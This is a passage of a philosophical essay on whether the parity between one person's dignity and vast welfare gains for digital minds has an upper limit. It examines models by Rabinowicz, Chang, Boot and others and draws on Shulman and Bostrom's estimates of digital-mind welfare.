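Anyone who thinks that a vast gain would end the parity must therefore also judge that for *some* n, however large, Accept(n) is better than Refuse. Utilitarians and anyone who believes in a fixed exchange rate will agree. Someone who finds the verdict on 10,000 years unclear but can't believe that it stays unclear for ever may agree too. Those who give dignity lexical priority will disagree, and so will those who share Nozick's view that other people's gains do not outweigh the loss to the person sacrificed. Those who accept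 Griffin's discontinuity will also disagree if they think that the woman's treatment is grave enough. Those who think that parity holds however large the gain disagree as well, though they need not say that refusing is better.

The example of careers gives the judgement some support, since a large enough salary can make a legal career better than a rival that was once on a par with it. Chang allows that the lawyer on $515,600 may have a better career than the hang glider, but her example supports the judgement less than it seems to, because a new value enters along with the money. Similarly, a billion good years might amount to a whole civilization with its own history and art, and that could be what makes accepting better. Someone could believe this and still deny that a billion separate, ordinary good years would be enough.

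Chang's talk of neighbourhoods supports the judgement more directly. If Refuse is on a par with both Accept(10,000) and Accept(1,000,000,000), then both must be in its neighbourhood, although one contains nearly a billion more good years. That is strange if each good year adds as much value as the last. Someone who thinks parity has no upper limit can answer that later years add less value, or that the neighbourhood is only a metaphor and not part of the definition of parity.

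Chang can use the comparison between Mozart and Talentlessi as a premise because nearly everyone agrees about it, but there is no such agreement about the woman and the billion years. The judgement that accepting eventually becomes better may still be true, but it needs its own defence. Anyone who makes that judgement is committed to an upper limit on parity, even if she cannot say how many years it would take to reach it.

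## A model of where parity begins and ends

Whether parity has an upper limit depends on which ways of weighing dignity against welfare are reasonable. Rabinowicz models this dependence precisely, starting from an idea that goes back to Franz Brentano and A. C. Ewing, that the better of two things is the one we ought to prefer. If people may reasonably weigh dignity and welfare differently, there are many permissible preference orderings, which are rankings of the options from most to least preferred. One option is better than another if every permissible ordering ranks it higher, and the two are equally good if every permissible ordering ranks them equally. If the permissible orderings disagree, the options are incommensurable, and they are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one to the other.

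Here, as Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) explain in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, a preference is "permissible" if it is not unfitting to its objects, which is different from being legally or morally allowed. The model therefore concerns what the agent may prefer, and showing what she may do requires a further argument.

### Exchange rates from 1,000 to 1,000,000 years

Suppose that each permissible ordering includes an exchange rate of *w* good digital years for one person's intact dignity, and that the permissible rates run from, say, 1,000 to 1,000,000 years. Someone whose rate is *w* prefers to accept if *n* is greater than *w* and to refuse if *n* is smaller.

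Accept(500) is then worse than Refuse, because even someone with the lowest permissible rate prefers refusing. Accept(50,000) is incommensurable with Refuse, because a person whose rate is 10,000 prefers accepting and a person whose rate is 200,000 prefers refusing. Both prefer Accept(50,001) to Accept(50,000), but they still disagree about whether to prefer it to Refuse, so all the premises of the small-improvement argument are true in the model. Accept(2,000,000) is better than Refuse because two million exceeds every permissible rate.

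At exactly 1,000,000 years, a person with the highest permissible rate is indifferent between accepting and refusing, and anyone with a lower rate prefers accepting. Accepting is therefore neither better than refusing nor equally good, but nobody may prefer refusing. Rabinowicz would call accepting "at least as good" as refusing, and he concludes that philosophers are wrong to define that phrase as "better or equally good".

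Everyone in this example would trade dignity for a large enough gain in welfare. The model treats no single exchange rate as correct and lets each person set her own, but Kant would presumably regard any preference for such a trade as unfitting. If only orderings that give dignity lexical priority are permissible, everyone must prefer refusing, and there is no parity.

### When accepting becomes better

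Later years might add less value than earlier ones. Let v(n) be the value of n good years, measured in the same units as *w*. A person whose rate is *w* prefers accepting exactly when v(n) is greater than *w*. Accepting is better only if every permissible ordering ranks it higher, so:

Accept(n) is better than Refuse if and only if v(n) > *w* for every permissible *w*.

If the highest permissible rate is 1,000,000 and every year counts equally, accepting becomes better at 1,000,001 years. A higher maximum widens the zone of parity but doesn't remove its upper limit. If the maximum is a trillion, for example, accepting becomes better at a trillion and one years.

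Accepting never becomes better if the permissible rates have no upper bound. However large n is, some permissible rate is then above v(n), and a person with that rate prefers refusing. If v(n) also grows without limit, each person with a permissible rate would prefer accepting for a large enough n, but there is no n at which they all would. For the rates to have no upper bound, there must be infinitely many of them, since any finite list of numbers has a largest member.

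A single permissible ordering that gives dignity lexical priority is also enough for parity to survive any welfare gain, even if every other rate is low. Hájek and Rabinowicz give a similar example about music. On some orderings, no number of extra listeners can make up for the drop from music to muzak. If other permissible orderings place the drop elsewhere, the larger audience may be neither better nor worse than the smaller one, however large it becomes. They call this persistent incommensurability.

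Finally, v(n) might level off too low for accepting to become better. Suppose it rises towards 800,000 without reaching it. A person whose rate is 900,000 then prefers refusing, however many good years there are. If v(n) rose towards 1,200,000 instead, it would eventually pass 1,000,000, the upper limit of the permissible rates, and accepting would become better. A ceiling on the value of welfare therefore prevents accepting from becoming better only if it is no higher than that limit.

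These are the only ways if every permissible ordering compares Refuse with every Accept(n). Rabinowicz also allows orderings with gaps, which represent people who neither prefer one of two options nor are indifferent between them. If a permissible ordering has a gap between Refuse and Accept(n) for every n, accepting never becomes better. Hájek and Rabinowicz think that such persistent gaps would "cry out for an explanation", and suggest that the person may be undecided between several complete orderings. But if she is still undecided at every n, those orderings must include lexical priority, rates without an upper bound, or a value of welfare that levels off too low.

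Now suppose that an option violates k people rather than one, and that each violation counts as much as the first. A person whose rate is *w* then prefers accepting only if v(n) is greater than k times *w*, so the comparison depends on the gain per violation, v(n)/k. If every year counts equally, gaining two million good years is better than sparing one person. If those years require 50 violations, the gain is 40,000 years per violation, and the options are incommensurable. With 5,000 violations, the gain falls to 400 years per violation, and accepting is worse.

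A project that needs a new captive for each new group of digital minds therefore can't leave the zone of parity by growing, because the years and the violations increase together, but a single experiment might leave it if the results can benefit any number of minds. The calculation assumes that losses of dignity add up across people, which someone who shares Nozick's view that people are separate might reject.

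### Degrees of support inside the zone

Accept(2,000) and Accept(900,000) are both incommensurable with Refuse, but Accept(900,000) seems much closer to being better. Hájek and Rabinowicz account for this by letting commensurability come in degrees. In their example, neither Einstein nor Bach seems the greater genius. It is a little easier to favour Einstein over Chopin, easier still to favour him over Schumann, and he was plainly a greater genius than Salieri. In their model, the proportion of permissible orderings that rank Einstein higher grows from Bach to Salieri. One thing is "almost better" than another if nearly all permissible orderings, but not all, rank it higher.

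When there are infinitely many orderings, the model uses weights that add up to 1 instead of proportions. The weights follow the mathematical rules of probability, but they represent how much consideration each set of orderings deserves.

Suppose the weight is spread evenly over the permissible rates on a logarithmic scale. The rates from 1,000 to 10,000 then have a third of the weight, as do those from 10,000 to 100,000 and those from 100,000 to 1,000,000. Two thirds of the orderings, by weight, rank Accept(100,000) above Refuse. If every year counts equally, the share that ranks Accept(n) higher is (log₁₀ n − 3)/3 inside the zone. Multiplying the years by ten adds 1/3 to the share, whereas adding one year to Accept(50,000) adds about three millionths. The table compares this with weight spread evenly over the rates themselves.

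| Good years, n | Accept(n) compared with Refuse | Share ranking Accept(n) higher, logarithmic spread | Share ranking Accept(n) higher, even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Worse | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | On a par | 33% | 1% |
| 50,000 | On a par | 57% | 5% |
| 100,000 | On a par | 67% | 10% |
| 500,000 | On a par | 90% | 50% |
| 2,000,000 | Better | 100% | 100% |

The middle rows differ greatly, and the model gives no reason to prefer either spread. Hájek and Rabinowicz say that we choose the weights by working backwards from comparisons we already accept. We would therefore need a view about how close Accept(100,000) is to being better than Refuse before choosing the logarithmic scale, so the figure of two thirds is no evidence that it is close. The ends of the zone don't depend on the weights.

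If the permissible rates have no upper bound, nobody can spread the weight evenly on a logarithmic scale, because infinitely many equal shares can't add up to 1. The weight has to decrease as the rates rise. Suppose the rates from 1,000 to 10,000 have half the weight, those from 10,000 to 100,000 a quarter, and so on. Then 63/64 of the orderings, or about 98 per cent, rank Accept(1,000,000,000) above Refuse, though it still isn't better than Refuse. As n grows, the share approaches 100 per cent without reaching it.

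The same is true of any other weighting if all the rates are finite and v(n) grows without limit. This assumes a standard condition on infinite sums of weights, which Hájek and Rabinowicz are willing to impose. So if parity has no upper limit only because the rates have none, accepting still becomes almost better than refusing, however strictly one defines "almost". Orderings that give dignity lexical priority can prevent this, but only if they have substantial weight. If they have 20 per cent of the total weight, the orderings that rank accepting higher can never have more than 80 per cent.

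Hájek and Rabinowicz argue that 98 per cent isn't enough to make accepting simply better, because we ought to prefer what is better, and we aren't required to prefer accepting if it is permissible to prefer refusing. They add that "almost better" is not transitive, which they use to resolve a puzzle in population ethics. Requiring unanimity gives minority views a great deal of influence. If there are infinitely many permissible orderings, a single one that gives dignity lexical priority can have zero weight and still keep accepting from being better.

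### Is the upper edge sharp?

If the permissible rates stop at exactly 1,000,000, one extra year makes accepting better than refusing. It is hard to believe that anything important changes at that point. Rabinowicz solves this by letting it be vague which orderings are permissible. Suppose the highest permissible rate is 500,000 on one reasonable way of making "permissible" precise, and 2,000,000 on another. Accept(400,000) is then definitely incommensurable with Refuse, and Accept(3,000,000) is definitely better. It is indeterminate whether Accept(1,000,000) is better or incommensurable.

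Broome's collapsing principle rules out this combination of vague edges and definite incommensurability. Carlson's example of the two philosophers counts against the principle, but as Rabinowicz notes, the indeterminacy there is between Alf being better than Beth and the two being equally good. To answer Broome, Rabinowicz needs a case in which it is indeterminate whether one thing is better than another or incommensurable with it. He suggests adding a person to the world whose welfare is near the top of the range where such additions seem neutral. The addition definitely doesn't make the world worse, but it may be indeterminate whether it makes the world better.

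Broome no longer claims that the principle holds in every case. In his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection *Value Incommensurability* (2022), he credits counterexamples to Elson, who prefers to holiday in large countries. Elson cares about size only insofar as it makes a country large. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, but it isn't definite that France is no better than Ireland. The principle therefore implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, which could be true only if France were definitely large. The same reasoning applied to France and China implies that France is definitely not large.

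Broome still believes that all incommensurability in goodness is vagueness. In his terms, there is one range of n where it is vague whether accepting is better than refusing, and another where it is vague whether refusing is better. If the ranges overlap, no Accept(n) is definitely incommensurable with Refuse. If there is a gap between them, every n in it is a case of what he calls hard incommensurateness. Rabinowicz's model allows such a gap, but Broome denies that one exists.

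The dispute makes little difference to whether the zone has an upper limit, because someone who believes in vagueness can use the same model. Hájek and Rabinowicz point out that she only has to treat each ordering as one way of making "better" precise.

Vagueness does allow an unusual intermediate position. Suppose that every reasonable way of making "permissible" precise sets a highest rate, but that no upper bound covers the highest rates set by all these ways. If every year counts equally, it is definitely true that accepting becomes better at some n, but there is no particular n at which accepting is definitely better. This position might suit someone who can't believe that parity lasts for ever but can't name a number of years that would end it.

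### Intervals instead of orderings

Another model, which may seem simpler, represents the value of Refuse by the whole interval from 1,000 to 1,000,000 good years. Joshua Gert proposed a model of this kind, in which one item is better than another only if its whole interval lies above the other's. This gives the right results so far, since 500 good years lies below the interval for Refuse, 50,000 lies inside it and 2,000,000 lies above it.

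Suppose we improve Refuse to Refuse+, in which the woman remains free and somebody also lives one good digital year. Refuse+ is plainly better than Refuse. But its interval runs from 1,001 to 1,000,001 and almost completely overlaps Refuse's, so Gert's rule implies that it isn't better. To count as better, Refuse+ would need an interval entirely above 1,000,000, which would also make it better than Accept(1,000,000). A single extra year could hardly do that. Chang (2005), in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, proves that, in general, Gert's rule never allows a small improvement to one of two items on a par to leave them on a par. She adds that an item's interval overlaps with itself, so the rule can't even count an item as exactly as good as itself.

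Permissible orderings avoid this problem. A person uses the same rate for Refuse and Refuse+, so whatever her rate, the extra year makes Refuse+ better. The intervals show only which rates are permissible for each option and omit the requirement that a person apply the same rate to both.

Chang looks for a better rule and proves that, given some plausible conditions, only one interval rule leaves room for parity. Under this rule, one item is better than another if both ends of its interval are at least as high and the intervals are not identical. Two items are on a par only if one interval extends both above and below the other. But the rule also implies that, of any three items on a par with one another, there are two such that anything better than both is also better than the third.

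In Chang's counterexample, apple, orange and pineapple juice are equally hard to rank for taste. A mixture of apple and orange may be better than either alone without being better than pineapple, and the same may be true of the other two mixtures. No assignment of intervals fits this pattern, so Chang concludes that interval models can't represent parity. Gert accepts that his original model had serious formal problems and offers an improved interval model in *Parity, Preference and Puzzlement* (2015).

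Three permissible orderings are enough to model the fruit juice example. They can be the preferences of three people who all prefer any mixture of two juices to either juice alone. Each person has a different favourite juice, which she prefers to the other two juices and to their mixture. All three prefer the mixture of apple and orange to apple or orange alone, but only the pineapple lover prefers pineapple to that mixture.

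### Whether Chang could accept the model

Chang could accept the model as a description of which options are on a par. She writes that it does not undermine her view that parity is a genuine fourth relation. Defining parity in terms of permissible preferences would not undermine that view either, because "better" and "equally good" can be defined the same way. Similarly, defining every colour by its wavelength would not show that red is less of a colour than blue.

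However, she doesn't accept that the model explains what parity is. She thinks how two things compare in value is a separate question from how a rational person should respond to them, and that connecting the two needs a substantive argument. The connection is also hard to state. If preferring an option involved judging it better, nobody who knew that Refuse and Accept(50,000) were on a par could fittingly prefer either. Rossi (2017), in *The Fitting-Attitude Analysis of Value Relations and the Preferences vs. Value Judgements Objection*, examines Rabinowicz's replies to this problem, one of which is that a preference is a disposition to choose something, not a judgement about its value.

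The model fits Chang's view of choice more closely. Suppose an agent turns down Accept(50,001) for Refuse, and someone then offers her Accept(50,000). If Refuse is on a par with both, each choice looks permissible by itself. But if she takes the second offer, she ends up with a worse option than the one she turned down. Chang therefore thinks that rejecting Accept(50,001) makes it irrational to switch to Accept(50,000) later. The model suggests a reason, since no single exchange rate would lead someone to make both choices. Preferring Refuse to Accept(50,001) requires a rate above 50,001, and preferring Accept(50,000) to Refuse requires a rate below 50,000.

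### Parity or incomparability

Chang objects that Gert's account of parity doesn't distinguish it from incomparability, because it may also be no mistake to choose either of two incomparable options. Rabinowicz distinguishes them by saying that Refuse and Accept(n) are on a par if one may prefer either, and incomparable if *every* permissible ordering has a gap between them. In that case, both preference and indifference would be unfitting. His most promising example is Sophie's choice, in which a mother must decide which of her children to save. Raz's example of a spouse who refuses to weigh companionship against money may be another.

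The numerical example doesn't show that dignity and welfare are on a par in this sense, because it assumes that every permissible ordering has an exchange rate and therefore no gaps. A follower of Raz could say that any exchange rate between a person's dignity and other people's good years is unfitting, and replace every rate with a gap. The model shows what the disagreement is about but doesn't settle it. It also allows mixed cases, in which one may prefer either option or have no preference at all.

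Carlson (2007), in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, tries to define parity without mentioning preferences. He finds Chang's description obscure. Chang compares the difference between two things on a par to the distance between London and Glasgow, which has a size but doesn't favour either city. Carlson objects that one city can't have more distance than another in the way that one thing can have more value than another.

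Roughly, Carlson's definition requires that neither of two things is better, and that some third thing is clearly better or worse than one of them and just at the edge of being better or worse than the other. (His name for this edge relation is also "almost better", but he doesn't mean a high proportion of orderings.) Suppose Accept(1,000) is the first option in the series that isn't worse than Refuse. It is worse than Accept(10,000) and just at the edge of being worse than Refuse, so Refuse and Accept(10,000) meet the definition. An edge at the lower end is enough, so parity in Carlson's sense could continue however large n became.

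But a believer in incomparability can describe the same pattern by saying that accepting is worse than refusing below 1,000 years and incomparable with it at 1,000 years or more. To rule this out, Carlson needs an even stronger version of Chang's disputed chaining argument, and he admits that without it his definition may not be sufficient for parity.

In defending the definition, Carlson assumes that if two things are on a par, anything *much* better than one is better than the other. This is much like Chang's idea that things on a par are in the same neighbourhood, and it would put an upper limit on parity if a billion good years are much better than 10,000. Rabinowicz's model doesn't require this assumption, and someone who thinks parity has no upper limit can keep Carlson's definition without it.

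## How wide a zone of parity can be, and how large digital gains could be

In the numerical example, the zone of parity ran from 1,000 to 1,000,000 good years, so its upper edge was a thousand times its lower edge. Those figures were only illustrative. If real zones are much narrower, parity gives dignity little protection against the amounts of welfare that digital minds might make possible.

### Large improvements that settle nothing

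The small-improvement argument adds a dollar or a year to one option. But Boot, in *Problems of Incommensurability*, claims that even doubling an option's benefits can leave a comparison unsettled, which he calls the "large improvement phenomenon". In his example, a health service can afford to treat 500 of the 1,000 patients with a certain disease. Half of the patients are gravely ill, and treatment would give each of them one quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which combines length and quality of life. The other half are less ill but would each gain two. Treating the gravely ill therefore yields 500 QALYs, and treating the others yields 1,000.

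Boot thinks neither policy is better, because treating the gravely ill helps the people in greatest need, while treating the less ill does more good in total. He then supposes that treating the less ill would yield 2,000 QALYs. He finds it plausible that even this great improvement would not make it better than treating the gravely ill.

The model of exchange rates can reproduce this pattern. Suppose someone counts each QALY for a gravely ill patient as *w* QALYs for a less ill one, so that treating the gravely ill is worth 500*w*. If treating the less ill gains 1,000 QALYs, she prefers it when *w* is below 2. If it gains 2,000, she prefers it when *w* is below 4. If the permissible weights run from 1.5 to 6, neither policy is better at a gain of 1,000 or 2,000 QALYs, but treating the less ill is better at any gain above 3,000. A large improvement can therefore leave the comparison unsettled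 even though a larger one would settle it.

Boot doubts that even a vastly greater health benefit would make treating the less ill clearly better. *The Right Balance* (Boot 2016) weighs the privacy of people who live near Heathrow Airport against the economic benefit of night flights, a conflict that came before the European Court of Human Rights. Here, though, Boot supposes that an enormous benefit outweighs privacy, that privacy outweighs a very small benefit, and that neither outweighs the other over a wide range in between. He does not argue for the claim that an enormous benefit would outweigh privacy.

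His earlier work suggests why there might be one. In *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*, Boot (2008) observes that a difference that matters in itself may "pale into insignificance" beside a much greater one. A somewhat higher salary may hardly count against a far more pleasant workplace, and we can see this without knowing any rate of exchange between the two. Similarly, one good day of digital life hardly counts against the woman's captivity. But if her captivity hardly counted against a billion good years, accepting would be better. Someone who shares Nozick's view that people are separate will deny that her captivity could ever count for so little.

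### A seventyfold disagreement

*The trade-off between severity of illness and treatment effect in cost-value analysis*, a study by the health economist Erik Nord (1993), inspired Boot's example. As Boot describes it, Nord asked members of the public and medical professionals how much total health benefit they would give up to put the worst-off patients first. The weights implied by their answers differed by a factor of 70. If the permissible exchange rates for dignity had the same spread and began at 1,000 good years, they would end at 70,000.

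Boot accepts that disagreement alone doesn't show that the options are on a par, because people also disagree about questions that have a single right answer. He thinks it is safer to reason in the other direction: if no single weight is right, we should expect reasonable people to choose different ones. He also finds it implausible that one weight is right and that all the rational, well-informed people who chose another are wrong. Even if he is right, some of them could be wrong, so the permissible weights could span much less than a factor of 70.

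A range also depends entirely on its two most extreme members, so one confused respondent could account for much of it. Part of any spread may come from how researchers put the question. *Does the Public Prefer Health Gain for Cancer Patients?*, a systematic review, reports that most of 19 earlier studies found that the public gives priority to severe illness, but that the weights were highly sensitive to the design of the experiment. *The significance of 'severity'*, which examines Nord's work, challenges those who would give priority to severe illness to define severity in a way that lets them defend that priority. Without such a definition, it is hard to say which of the respondents' weights are permissible.

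The true range could also be wider than the survey suggests, because there may be permissible weights that no respondent held. So Nord's figure is weak evidence about how wide a zone of parity can be.

### One's own life against two thousand others

Boot discusses an example from Parfit with a wider zone. Someone can save either her own life or the lives of distant strangers. Parfit thinks she might have sufficient reason to do either, whether there are two strangers or two thousand. If so, the number of strangers can grow a thousandfold without making it irrational for her to save herself.

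Parfit was replying to Henry Sidgwick, who believed that self-interested and impartial reasons cannot be compared. Parfit answered that some comparisons are clear, such as that it matters more to save a million people from death or agony than to save oneself from a minute of discomfort. He concluded that the two kinds of reason are comparable, though the comparison is often "very imprecise".

In the clear case, many more people are in danger and the agent has much less to lose than in the unclear one. The clear case therefore doesn't show that some number of strangers, such as a million, would make it irrational to save one's own life. Parfit's example supports a zone at least a thousand times as wide as its lower edge, but it doesn't establish where the zone ends.

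It also does not apply straightforwardly to dignity. People may have special reasons to care about their own survival, but the agent who chooses between Refuse and Accept(n) has nothing of her own at stake. Parfit's example could explain why the *woman* need not volunteer for the experiments, even to save two thousand lives. Adding that nobody may force her if she need not volunteer would support a constraint like Nozick's, which rules out accepting altogether, rather than parity.

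### Whether so wide a zone is still rough equality

Boot argues that Parfit's example is not a case of rough equality. If saving oneself and saving two strangers were roughly equal in value, then saving two thousand strangers, which is vastly better than saving two, should also be much better than saving oneself. But Parfit denies that saving two thousand strangers is much better than saving oneself.

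Boot uses the term "rough equality" only for cases in which a small improvement leaves the comparison unsettled but a large one would settle it, such as Parfit's question whether Proust or Keats was the greater writer. When even a large improvement settles nothing, he speaks of "incomplete comparability". The options are still comparable in each separate respect, and they would be comparable overall if the difference in one respect were trivial, but neither is better and they are not even roughly equal.

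Boot groups Chang with Parfit and says both would call the wide cases "very imprecise" equality. But Chang, in *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, argues that imprecise equality is not a form of equality, and that Parfit should have called it parity. The difference between two things on a par has a size but favours neither, so they need not contain nearly the same amount of value. Boot's argument against rough equality therefore does not refute her.

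A very wide zone is still hard to reconcile with Chang's idea that things on a par are in the same neighbourhood of value, because saving oneself would have to be close in value both to saving two strangers and to saving two thousand. She says only that things on a par are typically in the same neighbourhood, so there can be exceptions, but anyone who relies on one this large has to explain it.

Boot concedes that Parfit and Chang could keep their terms, because the large improvement phenomenon occurs whatever we call it. Boot also argues that parity and incomparability have the same consequences for choice, since in both cases reason permits either option and favours neither. If he is right, the choice of term doesn't change what the agent may do, but it does affect how a defender of dignity can explain the width of the zone. Calling dignity and welfare roughly equal implies that they are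 close in value, so a large enough welfare gain should outweigh dignity. Boot's description avoids this implication, but the defender can then no longer appeal to the familiar imprecision of comparing two writers.

### How digital minds might produce more welfare

Shulman and Bostrom describe nine ways in which digital minds might turn resources into welfare far more efficiently than humans do. All nine are conjectures about technology that doesn't yet exist. Three of them would mainly increase the number of good years:

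- **Copying.** Software can be duplicated quickly and exactly, so a population of digital minds could grow until it ran out of hardware or other resources.
- **Cost of living.** Digital minds need no food and never fall ill. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life.
- **Speed.** Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire. Shulman and Bostrom infer that digital minds with humanlike abilities could probably think at least thousands of times faster than we do, and perhaps millions. A mind running a thousand times faster would live through a thousand subjective years in one calendar year.

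Other routes would make each year better. Designers of a digital mind could leave out the boredom and tolerance that dull human pleasures. They might also create pleasures more intense than any humans can feel. Shulman and Bostrom offer an evolutionary reason to think this possible. A few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, but no single meal or mating brings a comparable gain, so there was stronger selection for extreme pain than for extreme pleasure. An engineered mind need not have the same imbalance.

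If welfare means getting what one wants, designers could give digital minds wants that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a preference that there be at least fourteen stars. They might also give them very strong preferences, although standard utility theory has no common scale for comparing the strength of different people's preferences. If welfare also includes goods such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, digital minds might have more of these than any human could. Designers could also vary the size of minds. If welfare grows faster than the cost of building larger minds, a few giant minds would produce the most welfare, and if it grows more slowly, vast numbers of tiny minds would. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient at producing welfare.

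Because there are so many routes, they consider it fairly certain that at least one would work once technology is mature. But the routes are not independent. If no machine can feel anything, for instance, neither longer digital lives nor more intense digital pleasures would produce any welfare on a theory that requires feeling. We also can't infer much from the number of routes about how large the gains would be.

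More recent work doesn't remove these doubts. In a list of propositions due to appear in a journal in 2025, Bostrom and Shulman tentatively suggest that running a program twice produces twice as much conscious experience as running it once, and that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation. Both claims matter when we multiply the number of copies by their speed. The more basic dispute McClelland described in 2026, over whether a computer could have any experiences at all, also remains open.

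It may be unclear whether an exact copy of a person is a new person or another instance of the same one. Someone could hold that repeating an identical life adds nothing of value. This objection would not apply if the copies led different lives after the copying.

### A billion years in one year

Suppose a million copies of a digital mind run at a thousand times human speed and all live well. Together they live a billion good years every calendar year, or about 32 every second. The table shows how long they would take to reach the upper edge of zones of three widths, assuming that every year counts equally and that it makes no difference whether the years belong to one vast beneficiary or to many small ones.

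| Upper edge divided by lower edge | Time to reach the upper edge if the lower edge is 1,000 years | Time to reach the upper edge if the lower edge is 1,000,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 37 minutes | 26 days |
| 1,000 | 8.8 hours | 1 year |
| 1,000,000 | 1 year | 1,000 years |

If the zone begins at 1,000 years and is as wide as Nord's range, the copies pass its upper edge in less than an hour. If its upper edge is a million times its lower edge, they take a year. If they ran a million times faster than humans instead of a thousand, every time in the table would be a thousand times shorter.

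These figures give the number of years the copies live, but n includes only the years that nobody would live if the agent refused. If refusing only delayed the copies, and they stopped on the same date either way, n would be the number of good years lost to the delay. Even a nine-hour delay would lose about a million good years.

Shulman and Bostrom cite Robin Hanson's argument that doubling a digital mind's speed would take nearly twice the hardware, up to speeds well above our own, and they expect further increases to become more expensive near the limits of technology. A million minds running at a thousand times human speed would therefore need roughly as much hardware as a billion at human speed. Higher speed delivers the good years sooner without greatly reducing the resources each one requires, so the total still depends on how much hardware and energy are available.

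### Whether finite resources make a wide zone enough

A defender of parity can reply that n has a limit, because only a finite amount of matter and energy is within anyone's reach. There is presumably a largest number of good years, N, that digital minds could ever live. If the upper edge of the zone lies above N, nobody will ever face a choice in which accepting is better than refusing. Parity would then protect dignity in practice without having to hold for every n.

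This is a reasonable reply for someone who only wants to know what to do, since an agent need not worry about offers that nobody could make. But the zone would have to be extremely wide. If a million copies ran for a million years at a million times human speed, the top of Shulman and Bostrom's range, they would live 10¹⁸ good years. To include them, a zone that began at 1,000 years would need an upper edge at least 10¹⁵ times its lower edge. The corresponding ratio for Nord's weights is 70, and Parfit's example supports one of at least 1,000. N could also be far larger than 10¹⁸, since a million copies would be fewer than the people in many cities.

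The reply also makes the woman's protection depend on facts that seem to have nothing to do with her. Suppose the invention of more efficient computers made N a hundred times larger than everyone had thought. The defender would then have to raise an upper edge set just above the old limit, although neither the wrong to the woman nor the value of a good year had changed. Someone who thinks of dignity as Kant did will find this unacceptable. A less strict defender might answer that many sound moral rules hold only because of how the world happens to be, but would still need a reason to put the edge so high.

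A zone of parity may be wide because imprecision multiplies across separate judgements. Comparing dignity with welfare may involve several, such as how bad captivity is compared with ordinary hardship, and how much worse it is when someone inflicts it deliberately. Suppose there are six such judgements, and reasonable people may differ by a factor of ten about each. If every combination of answers is permissible, the exchange rates span a factor of a million. A zone that wide is therefore not absurd, but a factor of 10¹⁵ would take fifteen such independent judgements, and it is hard to think of that many.

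Imprecision would also widen the zone in both directions. Suppose the exchange rates are centred on a million good years, on a logarithmic scale, and span a factor of 10¹⁵. The highest rate is about 3 × 10¹³ years, so the zone still excludes the 10¹⁸ years of the example. The lowest rate is only about twelve days. Refusing would then be no better than holding the woman captive to give a digital mind a fortnight of good life, which few defenders of dignity would accept. To keep the lower edge at 1,000 years, the defender has to centre the rates on about 32 billion years, and imprecision is no reason to do that.

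She might appeal to how different dignity and welfare are. Boot finds it implausible that any amount of one value is equivalent to an amount of a fundamentally different one. If he is right, dignity and welfare have no exact point of balance, but the zone of parity between them need not be enormously wide. Privacy and economic benefit are also very different, and Boot supposes that an enormous economic benefit outweighs privacy.

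The defender can still judge directly that 10¹⁸ good years do not outweigh such a grave wrong. Many people would agree with her, but this judgement rests on the importance of dignity, which the wide zone was supposed to protect. It also gives her no reason to think that 10¹⁹ years would be enough. If she doesn't think so, the limit on resources is irrelevant, because her actual view is that the zone has no upper edge.

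### Conflicts that a division of resources can avoid

Many conflicts between humans and super-beneficiaries would not require such a judgement. Suppose a government pays everyone, including digital minds, an equal basic income. If digital minds multiply quickly, the payment could fall below what a human needs to live on. The government could avoid this by reserving some resources for humans, and the reserve need not be large.

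Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: giving all resources to humans, giving them all to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. For someone who cares only about total welfare, the split is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to create so much wealth that even a tiny share would be enormous, so from an ordinary human point of view the split may be more than 90 per cent as desirable as keeping everything. The split also limits the damage if either side is mistaken about morality. Shulman and Bostrom think such an arrangement would be harder to keep stable once digital minds outnumbered humans and thought much faster.

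The split works because resources can be divided and humans could do very well with a small share. The agent cannot divide the choice between Refuse and Accept(n), because she either holds the woman captive or does not. But she may find another way to get the results, such as slower research with volunteers. If that produced 99.99 per cent of a billion good years, refusing would lose only the remaining 100,000, which is well inside a zone that runs from 1,000 to 1,000,000. If a trillion good years were at stake, refusing would lose 100 million, and accepting would again be better.

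## Versions of parity with no upper limit

Someone can think that no number of good years would be enough without ranking dignity above welfare. She can say that Accept(n) is worse than Refuse when n is small, and neither better nor worse once n passes some point, however large it becomes.

Parfit defended a similar view in population ethics. He wanted to avoid the conclusion that a vast population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. One way is to say that any number of people below a certain quality of life would be worse than some smaller number above it. Parfit's "Imprecise Lexical View" makes the weaker claim that no number of people with the lower quality of life would be *better*, though a large number might be imprecisely equal to the smaller population.

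Chang thinks even the weaker claim may be too strong. Suppose the line falls between upper-middle-class lives, which leave time for certain higher goods, and middle-class lives, which do not. The claim then implies that no number of people at the top of the middle class, even an infinite number, could be better than any of the upper-middle-class populations, and Chang doubts this. But her example depends on the two kinds of life being close. Freedom from captivity and good digital years are not neighbouring levels of the same good, so a defender of dignity can agree with her about the middle class.

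### No common ceiling, or a permissible priority

If the value of good years grows without limit, parity in the model of permissible orderings survives any welfare gain when either the exchange rates have no common ceiling or some permissible ordering gives dignity lexical priority. Parfit's view doesn't settle which of these applies. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, complain that his imprecise equality "lacked structure" and credit Hájek and Rabinowicz with improving on it by introducing degrees.

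The table compares the two at very high stakes. In the middle column, the weight halves with each tenfold rise in the rates, as in the earlier example. In the right-hand column, orderings that give dignity priority have a fifth of the weight, and the finite rates divide the rest in the same proportions.

| Good years, n | Share favouring Accept(n), no common ceiling | Share favouring Accept(n), one fifth give dignity priority |
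|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 87.5% | 70% |
| 10⁹ | 98.4% | 78.8% |
| 10¹² | 99.8% | 79.8% |
| 10¹⁸ | 99.997% | 79.998% |

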